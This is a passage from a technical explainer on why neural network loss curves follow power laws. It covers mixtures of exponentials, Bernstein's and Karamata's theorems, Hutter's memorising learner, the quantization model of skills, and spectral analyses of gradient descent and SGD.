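| 10 | 0.251 | 0.243 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.0785 | 0.0770 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.0238 | 0.0243 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.0065 | 0.0077 | 44% |
| 100,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000014 | 0.00077 | 100% |

From t = 1 to t = 1,000, the sum stays within 8% of the power law. At t = 10,000 it is 15% below it. By t = 100,000 only the slowest component is left, and the sum is an ordinary exponential with a half-life of about 69,000. Each component is important for only about a factor of ten in time before the next one replaces it.

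Extending the list of rates downwards forever would remove the final collapse and leave only small ripples, like those from the tiers of skills described earlier. The ripples here are about 4%, but they would be about two parts in a million if the rates were a factor of two apart, with weights still equal to the square root of the rate. A straight line on a log-log plot is therefore not enough to tell whether the rates are spread continuously or form a short, discrete list.

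Topollai and Choromanska point out that a true power law at late times needs weight at arbitrarily small decay rates, so a finite number of components can only approximate one over an intermediate range. A real model has finitely many components, so its power law should extend roughly from the time scale of its fastest component to that of its slowest. Observing a power law over three orders of magnitude in time therefore doesn't show that it will continue over a fourth.

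### When no power law results

If every component has the same rate, the mixture is a single exponential, and if the rates vary only slightly, it is nearly exponential in practice. For example, gamma-distributed rates with shape 100 and mean 1 typically differ from the mean by about 10%, and the loss is (1 + t/100)^(-100). At t = 10, 0.007% of the initial loss remains, compared with 0.005% for a pure exponential. The loss approaches a power law with an exponent of 100 only once t is well past 100, when less than 10^(-30) of the initial loss remains.

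A positive minimum rate always cuts the power law off. If no component decays more slowly than r_min, the loss must fall at least as fast as exp(-r_min t). For example, adding r_min to every gamma-distributed rate gives

L(t) = exp(-r_min t) (1 + st)^(-b)

This looks like a power law when t is between 1/s and 1/r_min, and like an exponential afterwards. If r_min is tiny, the cutoff may lie beyond any training run a developer can afford.

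The rates can also extend to zero but have too little weight near zero to produce a power law. Livi considers log-normal rates, whose logarithms have a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ. At late times ln L(t) behaves as −(ln t)²/(2σ²), so the curve falls faster than any power law but more slowly than an exponential. On log-log axes it bends steadily downwards. The bend is easy to miss when σ is large. With σ = 3, the local exponent rises by only about 0.2 for every tenfold increase in t, so a noisy curve could look straight over one or two decades.

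There can be even less weight near zero. Bingham estimates this weight for the stable distributions, whose transforms are exp(-t^a) with a between 0 and 1. For a = 1/2, ln U(r) behaves as −1/(4r) near zero and the loss is exp(-√t), a stretched exponential. The rough rule L(t) ≈ U(1/t) fails badly here. At t = 100 the loss is e^(-10), but the weight at rates below 1/100 is more than ten million times smaller. Almost all the remaining loss comes from components with rates around 1/20, which have decayed considerably but started with far more weight.

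### Bernstein's theorem

Many curves other than power laws are mixtures of decaying exponentials, and complete monotonicity is an exact test for them. A function is completely monotone if it is positive, its slope is never positive, its second derivative is never negative, and the signs of its higher derivatives keep alternating. Every decaying exponential has this property because each differentiation multiplies exp(-rt) by −r, and adding exponentials with positive weights preserves it. Sergei Bernstein proved in 1928 that, conversely, every completely monotone function is a mixture of exponentials with non-negative weights, and that only one distribution of rates produces it.

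The power law t^(-b), the gamma mixture (1 + st)^(-b) and the stretched exponential exp(-√t) are all completely monotone, so by Bernstein's theorem each is a mixture of exponentials. A researcher can therefore always write a power-law loss as such a mixture, whatever produced it, and the components need not correspond to anything in the model. For example, a single quantity that obeys dL/dt = −L⁴ has no parts, but it falls as t^(-1/3) at late times, and Bernstein's theorem still gives a rate distribution for it.

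In a mixture of exponentials, the proportional rate of decline never increases, because the fast components vanish first. Wang and colleagues measured token losses that start flat and then decline faster, so these losses are not mixtures of exponentials in training time. Their average can still follow a power law if the drops occur at suitably spread times, as the rule for jumps shows.

The test also depends on how one measures time. Developers vary the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, so a component's decay follows the sum of the learning rates over all steps more closely than the number of steps. For slow components, Topollai and Choromanska count each step of a linear warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from zero to its peak, as half a step. One of their runs had 128,000 steps, including 30,000 of warm-up, so it counts as 113,000 steps at the full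 rate.

### Recovering the rates from a noisy curve

Each mixture has only one rate distribution, so an exact loss curve would determine U. But calculating U from a measured curve is ill-conditioned, which means that tiny errors in the curve cause very large errors in the result.

The size of the problem follows from adding a ripple to a power-law density:

u(r) = r^(b-1) [1 + ε cos(ω ln r)]

The ripple also appears in the loss, but its relative size shrinks from ε to ε |Γ(b + iω)| / Γ(b), where i is the square root of −1. For b = 1/2, it shrinks by a factor of √cosh(πω), which grows almost exponentially with ω. A ripple that repeats once for every tenfold change in r is 51 times smaller in the loss, one that repeats twice is about 3,700 times smaller, and one that repeats three times is about 270,000 times smaller.

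Recovering the density means multiplying by these factors, which amplifies the noise along with the signal. If measurement error is 1% of the reducible loss, swings in the density between zero and twice its average, three times per decade, are not visible in the loss curve. The researcher can recover only the broad trend of the rates, unless they assume in advance that the density is smooth. An error in the estimated irreducible loss makes the recovery worse, because it changes the late part of the curve, which contains the evidence about slow components.

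Even a noise-free curve only weakly constrains the mixture that produced it. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Tauberian theorems* includes a result for sums with non-negative coefficients whose transform approaches a power law quickly, with a relative error that shrinks as a power. The result then guarantees only that the running total of the coefficients up to x matches its own power law to within a constant multiple of 1/ln x. The value of 1/ln x is 7% when x is a million and still nearly 4% when x is a trillion.

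### From the curve to the rates

For a mixture of exponentials, Karamata's theorem shows that the loss follows a power law at late times exactly when the weight at small rates does, but it doesn't explain why the weight would. Topollai and Choromanska, for instance, assume a power-law density near zero, as is standard in this kind of analysis. This assumption is as strong as the conclusion about late times. The reformulation is still useful because an experimenter may be able to measure or set the rates independently of the loss, and because the details of the fast components no longer matter.

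In Livi's model of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, the process that sets the decay rates determines whether a power law appears. The model describes how an input's influence on learning fades as the input recedes into the past. Each neuron has its own decay rate, and training moves the logarithm of that rate at random while pulling it back towards a typical value. If the pull grows in proportion to the distance from that value, the rates become log-normal and no power law results. If the pull on very slow neurons instead levels off at a constant strength κ, and the random motion has strength η, then U(r) is proportional to r^(κ/η) near zero, and the influence fades as a power law with exponent κ/η. Rare, large jumps in the rates can also sustain a power law. In the experiments, a network with fixed time scales kept its exponential decay when Livi added such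 jumps to its updates, while a network that could train a separate time scale for each neuron developed a broad spread of rates and a slowly fading influence.

Theorists have proposed several sources for the slowly decaying components of a trained model's loss. The decay rates could be the frequencies of skills in the data or the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix. For repeated attempts at a set of problems, *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) makes the corresponding assumption that the share of very hard problems follows a power law up to a slowly varying factor.

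## Derivation from skills with Zipf-like frequencies

If a model learns each skill at a rate proportional to how often it appears in the training data, the skill frequencies are the decay rates in the mixture. Zipf-like frequencies then make the rate distribution U(r) behave like a power law near zero, as Karamata's theorem requires. In the simplest example, the learner's expected error has an exact formula.

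### Hutter's memorising learner

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studies a learner that can only memorise. Each training example consists of an item and its label, and item i turns up with probability p_i, independently of the earlier examples. The learner stores every pair. It labels a familiar item correctly and makes an error on a new one. After n examples, the chance that it has never seen item i is (1 − p_i)^n, and the chance that the next example is item i is p_i. The expected error is therefore

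L(n) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

This is the probability that the next item is new. Hutter points out that the statistician Anne Chao used an equivalent model in 1981 to estimate the chance of discovering a new species.

For rare items, (1 − p_i)^n is very close to exp(-p_i n), so the error is a mixture of exponentials in which p_i is both the weight of item i and its decay rate. A rare item contributes little to the error, but its contribution shrinks slowly as n grows.

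Now suppose that p_i = c i^(-(1+α)). After n examples, the learner has probably seen the items with frequencies above 1/n, which are those up to rank k = (cn)^(1/(1+α)). The error is roughly the total frequency of the other items:

Σ p_i over i > k ≈ (c/α) k^(-α) = (1/α) c^(1/(1+α)) n^(-α/(1+α))

The decay exponent is therefore b = α/(1+α), which is always less than 1.

Karamata's theorem gives the same exponent as the cutoff estimate but corrects the constant. The total weight of items with frequencies up to r is U(r) ≈ (1/α) c^(1/(1+α)) r^b, so at late times the error is the cutoff estimate times Γ(1+b).

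For α = 1, a convenient choice is p_i = 1/(i(i+1)), or 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These frequencies sum to exactly 1 and behave as i^(-2) at high ranks, so c = 1 and L(n) ≈ Γ(3/2) n^(-1/2) = 0.886 n^(-1/2). After 100 examples, the items with frequencies below 1/100 are those from rank 10 onwards. Their total frequency is exactly 10%, while the exact error is about 8.8%. When Hutter fitted a power law to the exact curve, the exponent came out at 0.501. (If p_i is exactly proportional to i^(-2), even at the lowest ranks, the constant is 0.69 instead of 0.886.)

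Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, connects the two power laws through vocabulary growth. Hutter's learner makes one error for each distinct item it encounters, so its total errors after n examples grow as n^(1/(1+α)). This growth in distinct items is Heaps' law. Dębowski uses Heaps' law to derive Hilberg's hypothesis, a power law for the entropy of long texts, and then uses that hypothesis to derive the scaling law for the loss. The derivation holds under broad assumptions about the source of the text, so it doesn't depend on the details of a memorising learner.

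### Other frequency distributions

The table compares four frequency distributions. The Zipf-like rows use p_i = i^(-α) − (i+1)^(-α), which generalises the example above to other values of α.

| Frequencies | Expected error | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally common items | exp(-n/1,000) | 90% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| Each item half as common as the last | 1.44/n | 1.4% | 0.014% | 0.00014% |
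| Zipf-like, α = 1 | 0.886 n^(-1/2) | 8.8% | 0.89% | 0.089% |
| Zipf-like, α = 1/2 | 1.13 n^(-1/3) | 24% | 5.2% | 1.1% |

The error decays as a single exponential in n if all items are equally frequent. When frequencies fall exponentially, as exp(-γi), the error is close to 1/(γn). In that case each item's frequency is a fixed fraction of the previous item's, so the items rarer than 1/n have a total frequency roughly proportional to 1/n.

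Hutter shows that if infinitely many items have a positive frequency, the error is at least a constant times 1/n at infinitely many values of n, so 1/n is close to the fastest possible decay. Power laws are universal in the model in this weak sense, but most have an exponent of 1. An exponent near 1/3 requires a much heavier tail.

A power law with exponent 1 can also come from plotting the average error over all examples so far instead of the current error. For m equally common items, the average error falls as m/n, although the current error falls exponentially. For Zipf-like frequencies, averaging multiplies the error by 1/(1 − b) but doesn't change the exponent. Under squared error, noisy labels add a term that decays like the running average. The error then falls as 1/n instead of exponentially for equally common items, but the exponent for Zipf-like items stays the same.

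### The quantization model

Hutter calls the memorising learner "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning. A network that has learned to add can solve sums it has never seen, while the memorising learner would fail on each new one. Michaud and colleagues keep the Zipf-like frequencies but replace the items with skills, which they call quanta. Their quantization hypothesis has three parts:

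- Prediction depends on a countable set of discrete skills, each of which a model either has or lacks.
- Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
- The frequencies with which the data use the skills follow a power law, p_i ∝ i^(-(1+α)).

The derivation assumes that each token depends on at most one skill, and that learning a skill lowers the loss by the same amount δ on every token that uses it. A model that has learned the k most frequent skills then has a reducible loss of δ times the total frequency of the remaining skills, which is proportional to k^(-α).

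The network learns more common skills first. Learning skill i lowers the average loss by δp_i, so a network with room for only k skills does best by learning the k most common ones. A skill that appears in more training examples also contributes more to the average gradient, which is used to adjust the network's parameters. This argument assumes that the skills are independent, which is a simplification because some skills depend on others, as long multiplication depends on addition.

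Michaud and colleagues then relate k to the resources. If every skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters can hold N/C skills, and the reducible loss is proportional to N^(-α). If a network needs τ examples to learn a skill, the rarest skill it can learn from D examples satisfies D p_k = τ. This gives k ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)) and a reducible loss proportional to D^(-α/(1+α)). The same exponent applies to training steps if the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_i. The exponents a for model size and b for data are therefore

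a = α and b = α/(1+α) = a/(1+a)

The exponent is smaller for data than for parameters because each new skill is rarer than the last, so it takes more data to learn but no more parameters to store. With α = 1/2, doubling the number of skills requires twice as many parameters and 2.8 times as much data. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the reducible loss by 29%, while doubling the data lowers it by 21%. The corrected Chinchilla exponents do not fit this relation, because the exponent for data (0.37) is slightly larger than the one for parameters (0.35).

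In this model, a better architecture can improve the coefficient of the power law without changing the exponent. An architecture that needs half as many parameters per skill reaches the same loss with half as many parameters in total. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts the quantization model to explain how an all-or-nothing advantage on synthetic tasks could lead to a smooth improvement on ordinary text. Its hybrid networks can express some computations that transformers cannot, and language modelling requires a network to learn many separate tasks.

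### The shape of a single skill's learning curve

A skill in the quantization model arrives all at once, while Hutter's expected error on an item decays exponentially. The exponent b is the same in both cases. Suppose that after t examples, the share of skill i's loss that remains is g(p_i t), where g is any decreasing curve that starts at 1. The argument p_i t is the expected number of examples that have used the skill. The reducible loss is then

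L(t) = δ Σ p_i g(p_i t)

Replacing the sum with an integral and substituting u = p_i t gives

L(t) ≈ δ [c^(1/(1+α)) / (1+α)] t^(-b) ∫ u^(b-1) g(u) du

with b = α/(1+α) and u running from 0 to infinity. The shape of g affects only the integral, which is a constant. For α = 1/2, the integral is 3 if the skill arrives in a step at u = 1, and 2.68 if the loss decays as exp(-u). It is 3.03 for the sigmoid 1/(1+u⁴), which stays flat at first and then drops. The loss on a token can therefore plateau before it falls, as Wang and colleagues observed, without affecting the exponent of the average.

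In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this result. They also show that the exponent for data stays the same if a skill requires m examples instead of one. The loss can still be much higher. With α = 1/2, a learner that needs 100 examples per skill has about five times the loss of a learner that needs one, at every large dataset size.

Zou and colleagues describe learning as the advance of an "effective frontier", a rank that separates learned patterns from unlearned ones. Their definition requires this boundary to become sharp relative to its rank, but it doesn't under exponential learning. For α = 1/2, the rank at which a skill is 10% learned is always nearly eight times the rank at which one is 90% learned. The integral gives the same exponent without requiring a sharp boundary.

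The result requires the integral to be finite, so g must fall faster than u^(-b). If the loss on each skill fell as a slower power law, u^(-q) with q below b, most of the remaining loss would come from common skills and the total would fall as t^(-q). The loss curves for different skills must also coincide when plotted against p_i t. If rare skills needed more examples than common ones, the exponent would change.

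### Frequency and difficulty

A skill may be slow to learn because it is rare or because it is hard, and the basic model includes only rarity. Suppose the number of examples needed to learn skill i grows as i^d, and the amount by which it lowers the loss when used shrinks as i^(-s). The learning time is then proportional to i^(1+α+d), so a model acquires about t^(1/(1+α+d)) skills by time t. The reducible loss after k skills is proportional to k^(-(α+s)). Together these give

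b = (α + s) / (1 + α + d)

With α = 1/2, and all skills equally hard to learn and equally valuable when used, b is 1/3. If rare skills are harder to learn, with d = 1/2, b falls to 1/4. If they are instead less valuable when used, with s = 1/4, b rises to 1/2, because the skills the model has not yet learned matter less. An exponent of 1/3 could also come from α = 1 and d = 1, so we cannot infer the frequencies from the loss curve alone.

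Skills can also differ in how many parameters they take up. If skill i takes up a number proportional to i^e, the exponent a becomes (α + s)/(1 + e). The relation b = a/(1+a) then fails unless d and e happen to offset each other, so its failure in practice would not rule out Zipf-like skills.

Michaud and colleagues consider a case in which learning a rarer skill reduces the loss more on its associated token. This happens if a model that lacks the skill can only predict the token from its overall frequency p_i, because its loss on that token is then −ln p_i, and learning the skill perfectly removes that loss. The reducible loss becomes a sum of terms in k^(-α) and k^(-α) ln k, where k is the number of learned skills, which is only approximately a power law. For α = 1/2 and 10,000 learned skills, the local exponent in k is about 0.42 instead of 0.5. If learning a skill instead multiplies the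 probability of the correct token by a fixed factor, it reduces the loss by the same amount on every token, and the power law is exact.

If the learning time is instead proportional to p_i^(-β), then b = α/(β(1+α)). Zou and colleagues derived values of β of at least 2 for deep linear networks, in which several layers of weights multiply one another, and estimated 2.03 in a synthetic classification task. With β = 2, an exponent b of 1/3 would require α = 2 instead of 1/2. Michaud and colleagues found a β below 1 in their sparse-parity experiments, where the learning time grew as p_i^(-0.81).

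Differences in difficulty can produce a power law even when all skills are equally common, because the harder skills supply the slow components of the mixture. Suppose a million equally common skills vary in difficulty so that the share with learning rates up to r is proportional to r^(1/3). The loss then falls as t^(-1/3) until only the hardest few skills remain.

### Frequencies proportional to 1/i

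Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's original law, with frequency proportional to 1/i, which corresponds to α = 0. The formula b = α/(1+α) then gives b = 0, not an exponent near 1/3. Getting b = 1/3 from frequencies alone requires α = 1/2, so frequencies must fall as i^(-3/2). The skill at rank 10,000 would then be a million times rarer than the most common skill, compared with about 10,000 times rarer for words.

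Frequencies exactly proportional to 1/i are possible only for a finite list. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a memorising learner's error is about 64% after 100 words, 41% after 1,000 and 18% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in data removes about 23 percentage points, rather than a fixed share of the remaining error. The local exponent rises from 0.16 to 0.25 and then to 0.50, so it passes through 1/3 without settling there.

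Hutter saw a similar steepening with real word frequencies, taken from the first 20,469 words of a book in a standard collection of test files. A power law fitted to the learning curve had an exponent of 0.246 over the first 1,000 words and 0.479 over the whole range. More than half of the distinct words appeared only once. Because the number of distinct words was finite, the error eventually decayed exponentially.

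*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) proves a corresponding result for a model trained by gradient descent to predict each word from the previous one. With V words and frequencies proportional to 1/i, the number of steps needed to cut the reducible loss to a fraction ε of its initial value grows as V^(1-ε). Halving this loss takes about √V steps, and removing 90% of it takes about V^0.9. When frequencies fall faster than 1/i, the number of steps no longer depends on V and grows as (1/ε)^((1+α)/α), so the loss again falls as t^(-α/(1+α)). The predictions for 1/i frequencies closely matched training on web text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

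The training method affects this result. Sign descent, a simplified version of the widely used Adam optimiser, changes every parameter by the same amount regardless of the size of its gradient. This speeds up learning of rare words, whose gradients are small. Kunstner and Bach show that for 1/i frequencies, the number of steps sign descent needs grows only as √V, even when the target loss is low. The assumption that learning time is proportional to 1/p_i therefore fits gradient descent better than sign descent.

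Frequencies of 1/i could still produce b = 1/3 if the value of a skill also fell with rank. The formula for b gives 1/3 when α = 0, d = 0 and s = 1/3. But s would then determine the exponent, and Zipf's law for words would not explain it. The quantization model avoids this problem by assuming a steeper distribution for skills than for words. That assumption is an empirical claim, and skills are much harder to count than words.

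### Repeated data

Hutter's learner needs to see each item only once, so a second pass over the data doesn't help it. A network learns more gradually, so repetition can help. Suppose that learning a skill requires τ different examples of it in the dataset, and that training must present T examples of it, counting repeats. If T is larger than τ, repeated data are as good as new data for the first T/τ passes and add nothing afterwards. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, because Michaud and colleagues' exponents for data and for training steps are the same.

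Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, find that the limit does depend on dataset size. They define the effective reuse rate as the factor by which a single-pass dataset would have to grow to match K passes over the original one. For linear regression on Zipf-distributed data, this rate is close to K at first, then levels off at a value that grows as a power of the dataset size. In their language model experiments, the number of passes at which the benefit levelled off grew with the logarithm of the dataset size. An earlier formula from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) capped the benefit at about 16 times the original data for datasets of any size. That formula and the simple argument from T and τ both wrongly treat the limit as independent of dataset size.

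### Joint limits on model size and data

Both model size and data can limit a real training run. If a network learns a skill only when it has enough capacity and enough examples, the number of skills it learns is the smaller of N/C and (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)). The reducible loss is then the larger of the size penalty and the data penalty. Zou and colleagues adopt this rule and add training steps as a third limit.

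The rule also determines how to divide a computing budget, which is roughly proportional to ND. Balancing the two penalties makes the best N grow as the budget to the power 1/(2+α), and the best D as the budget to the power (1+α)/(2+α). For α = 1/2, these powers are 0.4 and 0.6. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing size and data at about the same rate, which corresponds to α near zero. Zou and colleagues argue that Kaplan's group reached a different recommendation because training steps, not data, limited the performance of its models.

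In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested joint laws on models trained repeatedly on the same text. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, and tuned the number of passes and the regularization (methods that limit overfitting) in each case. They found that extra data helped larger models more, because a small model cannot make full use of the extra text. In the additive formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, extra data lower the loss by the same amount at every model size.

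A law based on skills allows for this interaction. If U is the number of unique tokens, the version that Xu and colleagues call the Quanta law is

L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

The expression in brackets is the inverse of the number of skills learned. Only its two limits come from the quantization model, which gives N^(-α) when data are unlimited and U^(-α/(1+α)) when size is unlimited. Adding the two terms is a convenient way to join the limits. Xu and colleagues therefore introduce a constant ρ that controls how sharply one limit gives way to the other, and call the result SoftQ:

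L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Setting ρ = 1 gives the Quanta law, and setting ρ = α gives an additive law like that of Hoffmann and colleagues, but with the two exponents tied together. As ρ grows, the formula approaches the rule that the larger penalty determines the loss.

The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of each law's predictions, in units of loss. For the held-out test, Xu and colleagues fitted the laws to the smaller datasets and predicted the loss at 400 million tokens. The last column uses measurements from a different research group.

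| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 models | Held-out models | Other group's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues (additive) | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Quanta law has the fewest constants and still predicts about twice as well as the additive law on the first two tests. This is good evidence that size and data interact when text is scarce, but weaker evidence that skills cause this interaction, because the improvement from Quanta to SoftQ comes from a constant that the theory does not supply.

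Models that start from the same frequencies can also produce an additive law. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) extends Hutter's learner by storing the items in a matrix of limited width w, so that memories can interfere. The error is approximately n^(-α/(1+α)) + w^(-q), where q depends on how strongly the learner stores common items relative to rare ones. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) likewise limits the width of a word-prediction model, to separate the effect of capacity from those of finite data and incomplete training. The frequencies determine the data exponent in Hutter's extended learner, but how a network stores what it learns affects both the size exponent and the form of the joint law.

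The constants in the SoftQ fit are also hard to interpret. For an infinitely large model, the fitted exponent for data is 0.125, which implies an α of only 0.14. The irreducible loss is 0.306, compared with 1.82 in the corrected Chinchilla fit. The two studies used different text, but a gap this large probably means that SoftQ's estimate of the irreducible loss is too low. If so, the exponent is too small as well. SoftQ's datasets differ in size by only a factor of four, which is too narrow a range to determine either constant.

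## Derivation for gradient descent on data with a power-law spectrum

Gradient descent can produce a power law without discrete skills. The argument applies to models that are linear in their parameters and trained on squared error. The error of such a model splits into independent components that each decay exponentially. Their decay rates come from a list of numbers called the spectrum, and if the spectrum follows a power law, the loss can too.

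### How gradient descent splits the error

Consider a model that predicts a number y by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding up the results. Its loss is half the average squared error, and some ideal set of weights w* predicts y perfectly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights w in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With very small steps, they obey

dw/dt = −H (w − w*)

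where H is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of features varies together. Because features are usually correlated, the speed at which one weight improves depends on the errors in the others.

Eigenvectors remove this dependence. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor, which equals the variance of the data in that direction. For example, suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The eigenvector along which both features rise together has λ = 1.8, and the eigenvector along which one rises as the other falls has λ = 0.2.

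Let δ_k be the error in the weights along eigenvector k. The equation for w then separates into dδ_k/dt = −λ_k δ_k, so δ_k shrinks as exp(-λ_k t). The loss depends on the squares of these errors, which doubles the rate:

L(t) = ½ Σ c_k² exp(-2λ_k t)

Here c_k² = λ_k δ_k(0)² is the target weight in direction k, the amount the model has to learn there. In the two-feature example, the first direction has 2.7% of its initial loss left at t = 1, while the second has 67%. The total loss is a sum of exponentials with decay rates 2λ_k and nonnegative weights, as Karamata's theorem requires.

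With finite steps of size η, the factor exp(-2λt) becomes (1 − ηλ)^(2t). Training is unstable if η is larger than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, so larger steps can speed up the slow directions only up to that limit.

A neural network's output is not linear in its parameters, but in a very wide network each parameter may move so little during training that the output changes almost linearly with the parameters. The neural tangent kernel then replaces H. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another, and its eigenvectors are functions of the input. Theorists call training lazy if this kernel stays fixed.

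### The exponent κ/ν

Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021), in *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, assume two power laws. The eigenvalues, sorted from the largest down, fall as λ_n ~ Λ n^(-ν), and the target weight remaining beyond direction n falls as K n^(-κ). The loss at late times is then

L(t) ~ (K/2) Γ(κ/ν + 1) (2Λt)^(-κ/ν)

The loss along direction n decays at rate 2Λ n^(-ν), so the directions with rates up to r are those with n ≥ (2Λ/r)^(1/ν). Their total weight is U(r) = (K/2)(r/2Λ)^(κ/ν). Applying Karamata's theorem to U(r) gives the formula for the loss.

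If ν = 1.5, κ = 0.5 and Λ = K = 1, the loss is about 0.35 t^(-1/3). At t = 1,000, the loss is 0.035, and the model has learned most of what there is to learn in about the first 160 directions. Training eight times as long lets it learn four times as many directions, which halves the loss.

Hutter's memorising learner with α = 1/2 has the same two exponents. In that model, an item's frequency is both its decay rate and its weight, so κ always equals ν − 1. In the spectral theorem, κ and ν can vary separately.

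The values ν = 1.5 and κ = 0.5 also arise in a problem with no power law in its inputs. Velikanov and Yarotsky studied a wide network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The network learns whether a point in d-dimensional space lies inside some region. They derived ν = 1 + 1/d and κ = 1/d, which give an exponent of 1/(d + 1), or 1/3 in the plane (d = 2). In their experiments, the points came from eight Gaussian clusters. The power laws arise from the kink in the ReLU function and the sharp edge of the region. For a smoother target, the output of another random ReLU network, the exponent tripled to 3/(d + 1).

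*Tight Convergence Rate Bounds for Optimization Under Power Law Spectral Conditions* (Velikanov and Yarotsky, 2022) measured both exponents for a lazily trained classifier of MNIST handwritten digits. The measured values, ν ≈ 1.35 and κ ≈ 0.34, predict a loss exponent of 0.25, and the loss fell with that exponent until very late in training. Halving the loss therefore took 16 times as many steps.

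A classical bound decreases faster with the number of steps, but it is too loose to be useful when κ/ν is at most 1. It limits the loss after n steps to a constant times D²/n, where D is the distance from the initial weights to the ideal ones. For these values of κ/ν, D is infinite in the idealised problem and very large in a finite one. In the example with ν = 1.5 and κ = 0.5, the initial weight error is about equally large in each of infinitely many directions, so D is infinite.

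### Noise from small batches

Developers usually train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small batch of examples. The random error in this estimate moves the weights off the path that full-batch gradient descent would take. If the labels are exact, this error shrinks along with the loss, because a model that fits every example has a gradient of zero on every batch.

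Velikanov, Kuznedelev and Yarotsky (2022), in *A View of Mini-Batch SGD via Generating Functions*, write the average loss after T steps as

L(T) = V(T) + Σ U(T − s) L(s), summed over the earlier steps s

The signal term V(T) is the loss that would remain without noise. The noise term U(j) is the extra loss that the noise from one unit of loss causes j steps later. This equation uses an approximation because the noise depends on more than the spectrum. The approximation is exact for Gaussian features and worked well on MNIST and the image dataset CIFAR-10.

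To solve the equation, they use generating functions, which combine a whole sequence into one function. The generating function of the loss is the sum of L(t) z^t over all t. If G_V and G_U are the corresponding functions for V and U, the equation becomes simple algebra:

G_L(z) = G_V(z) / (1 − G_U(z))

When z is close to 1, z^t stays near 1 for a long time, so the behaviour of G_L near z = 1 reflects the late losses. A Tauberian theorem converts that behaviour into a growth rate for the running total of a sequence. Velikanov and colleagues apply it to the sequence t L(t), whose sum still diverges when the loss falls faster than 1/t. Because the theorem doesn't determine the individual terms, they assume that the individual losses are as regular as the total. Yarotsky and Velikanov (2024), in *SGD with memory*, instead expand the loss into chains of noise events and obtain the late loss directly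 from U and V.

The noise has its own exponent, which follows from the argument already used for the signal. In direction k, the variance of the noise is proportional to λ_k, and a squared weight error adds to the loss in proportion to λ_k. The noise term is therefore a mixture of exponentials with weights λ_k². The total of these weights beyond direction n falls as n^(-(2ν − 1)), so 2ν − 1 takes the place of κ, and U(j) falls as j^(-(2 − 1/ν)). The slower of the two decays sets the exponent of the loss:

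L(t) ∝ t^(-min(κ/ν, 2 − 1/ν))

Noise limits the exponent only if κ is larger than 2ν − 1, meaning the target lies mostly in directions that are quick to learn. With ν = 1.5, the threshold is κ = 2, so the example with κ = 0.5 keeps its exponent of 1/3. With κ = 3, noise would lower the exponent from 2 to 4/3, but this may happen so late that no realistic run reaches that stage.

Noise can still raise the loss substantially when it does not affect the exponent. In the signal-dominated case, it multiplies the late loss by 1/(1 − S), where S is the sum of all the U(j). If S is 1/2, the loss doubles, and with an exponent of 1/3, training takes eight times as many steps to reach the same loss as without noise. If S is above 1, the loss diverges. For an infinite spectrum with ν at most 1, this happens at any constant learning rate, however small.

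Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, also mostly changes the constant. Yarotsky and Velikanov prove that every stable method with fixed settings and a finite memory of past steps has the same exponent as plain SGD in the signal-dominated case. Without batch noise, a schedule that gradually increases the momentum doubles the exponent, but with small batches the same schedule makes training diverge. Yarotsky (2025), in *Corner Gradient Descent*, shows that a method with infinite memory can multiply the exponent by up to

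min(2, ν, 2ν/(κ + 1))

despite the noise. For ν = 1.5 and κ = 0.5 the factor is 1.5, which raises the exponent from 1/3 to 1/2. A version that stored only five auxiliary vectors came close to the predicted speed-up on synthetic data and MNIST.

### Separate limits from time, model size and data

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, add a finite model and a finite dataset. The target depends on a practically infinite list of features, but a model with N parameters has access to only N random mixtures of them. It trains on P examples, which it can reuse, for a time t. When only one of these resources is scarce, the reducible loss is approximately

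- t^(-κ/ν) if training time is the limit,
- N^(-κ) if model size is the limit,
- P^(-κ) if data are the limit.

The last two formulas hold for κ below 2ν, which Bordelon and colleagues say is nearly always true of natural data. In each case, the model learns the target in roughly the first k directions and misses the rest, which leaves a loss of k^(-κ). If model size N or dataset size P is the limit, k is proportional to it. If training time t is the limit, k grows only as t^(1/ν), because each new direction takes longer to learn than the last.

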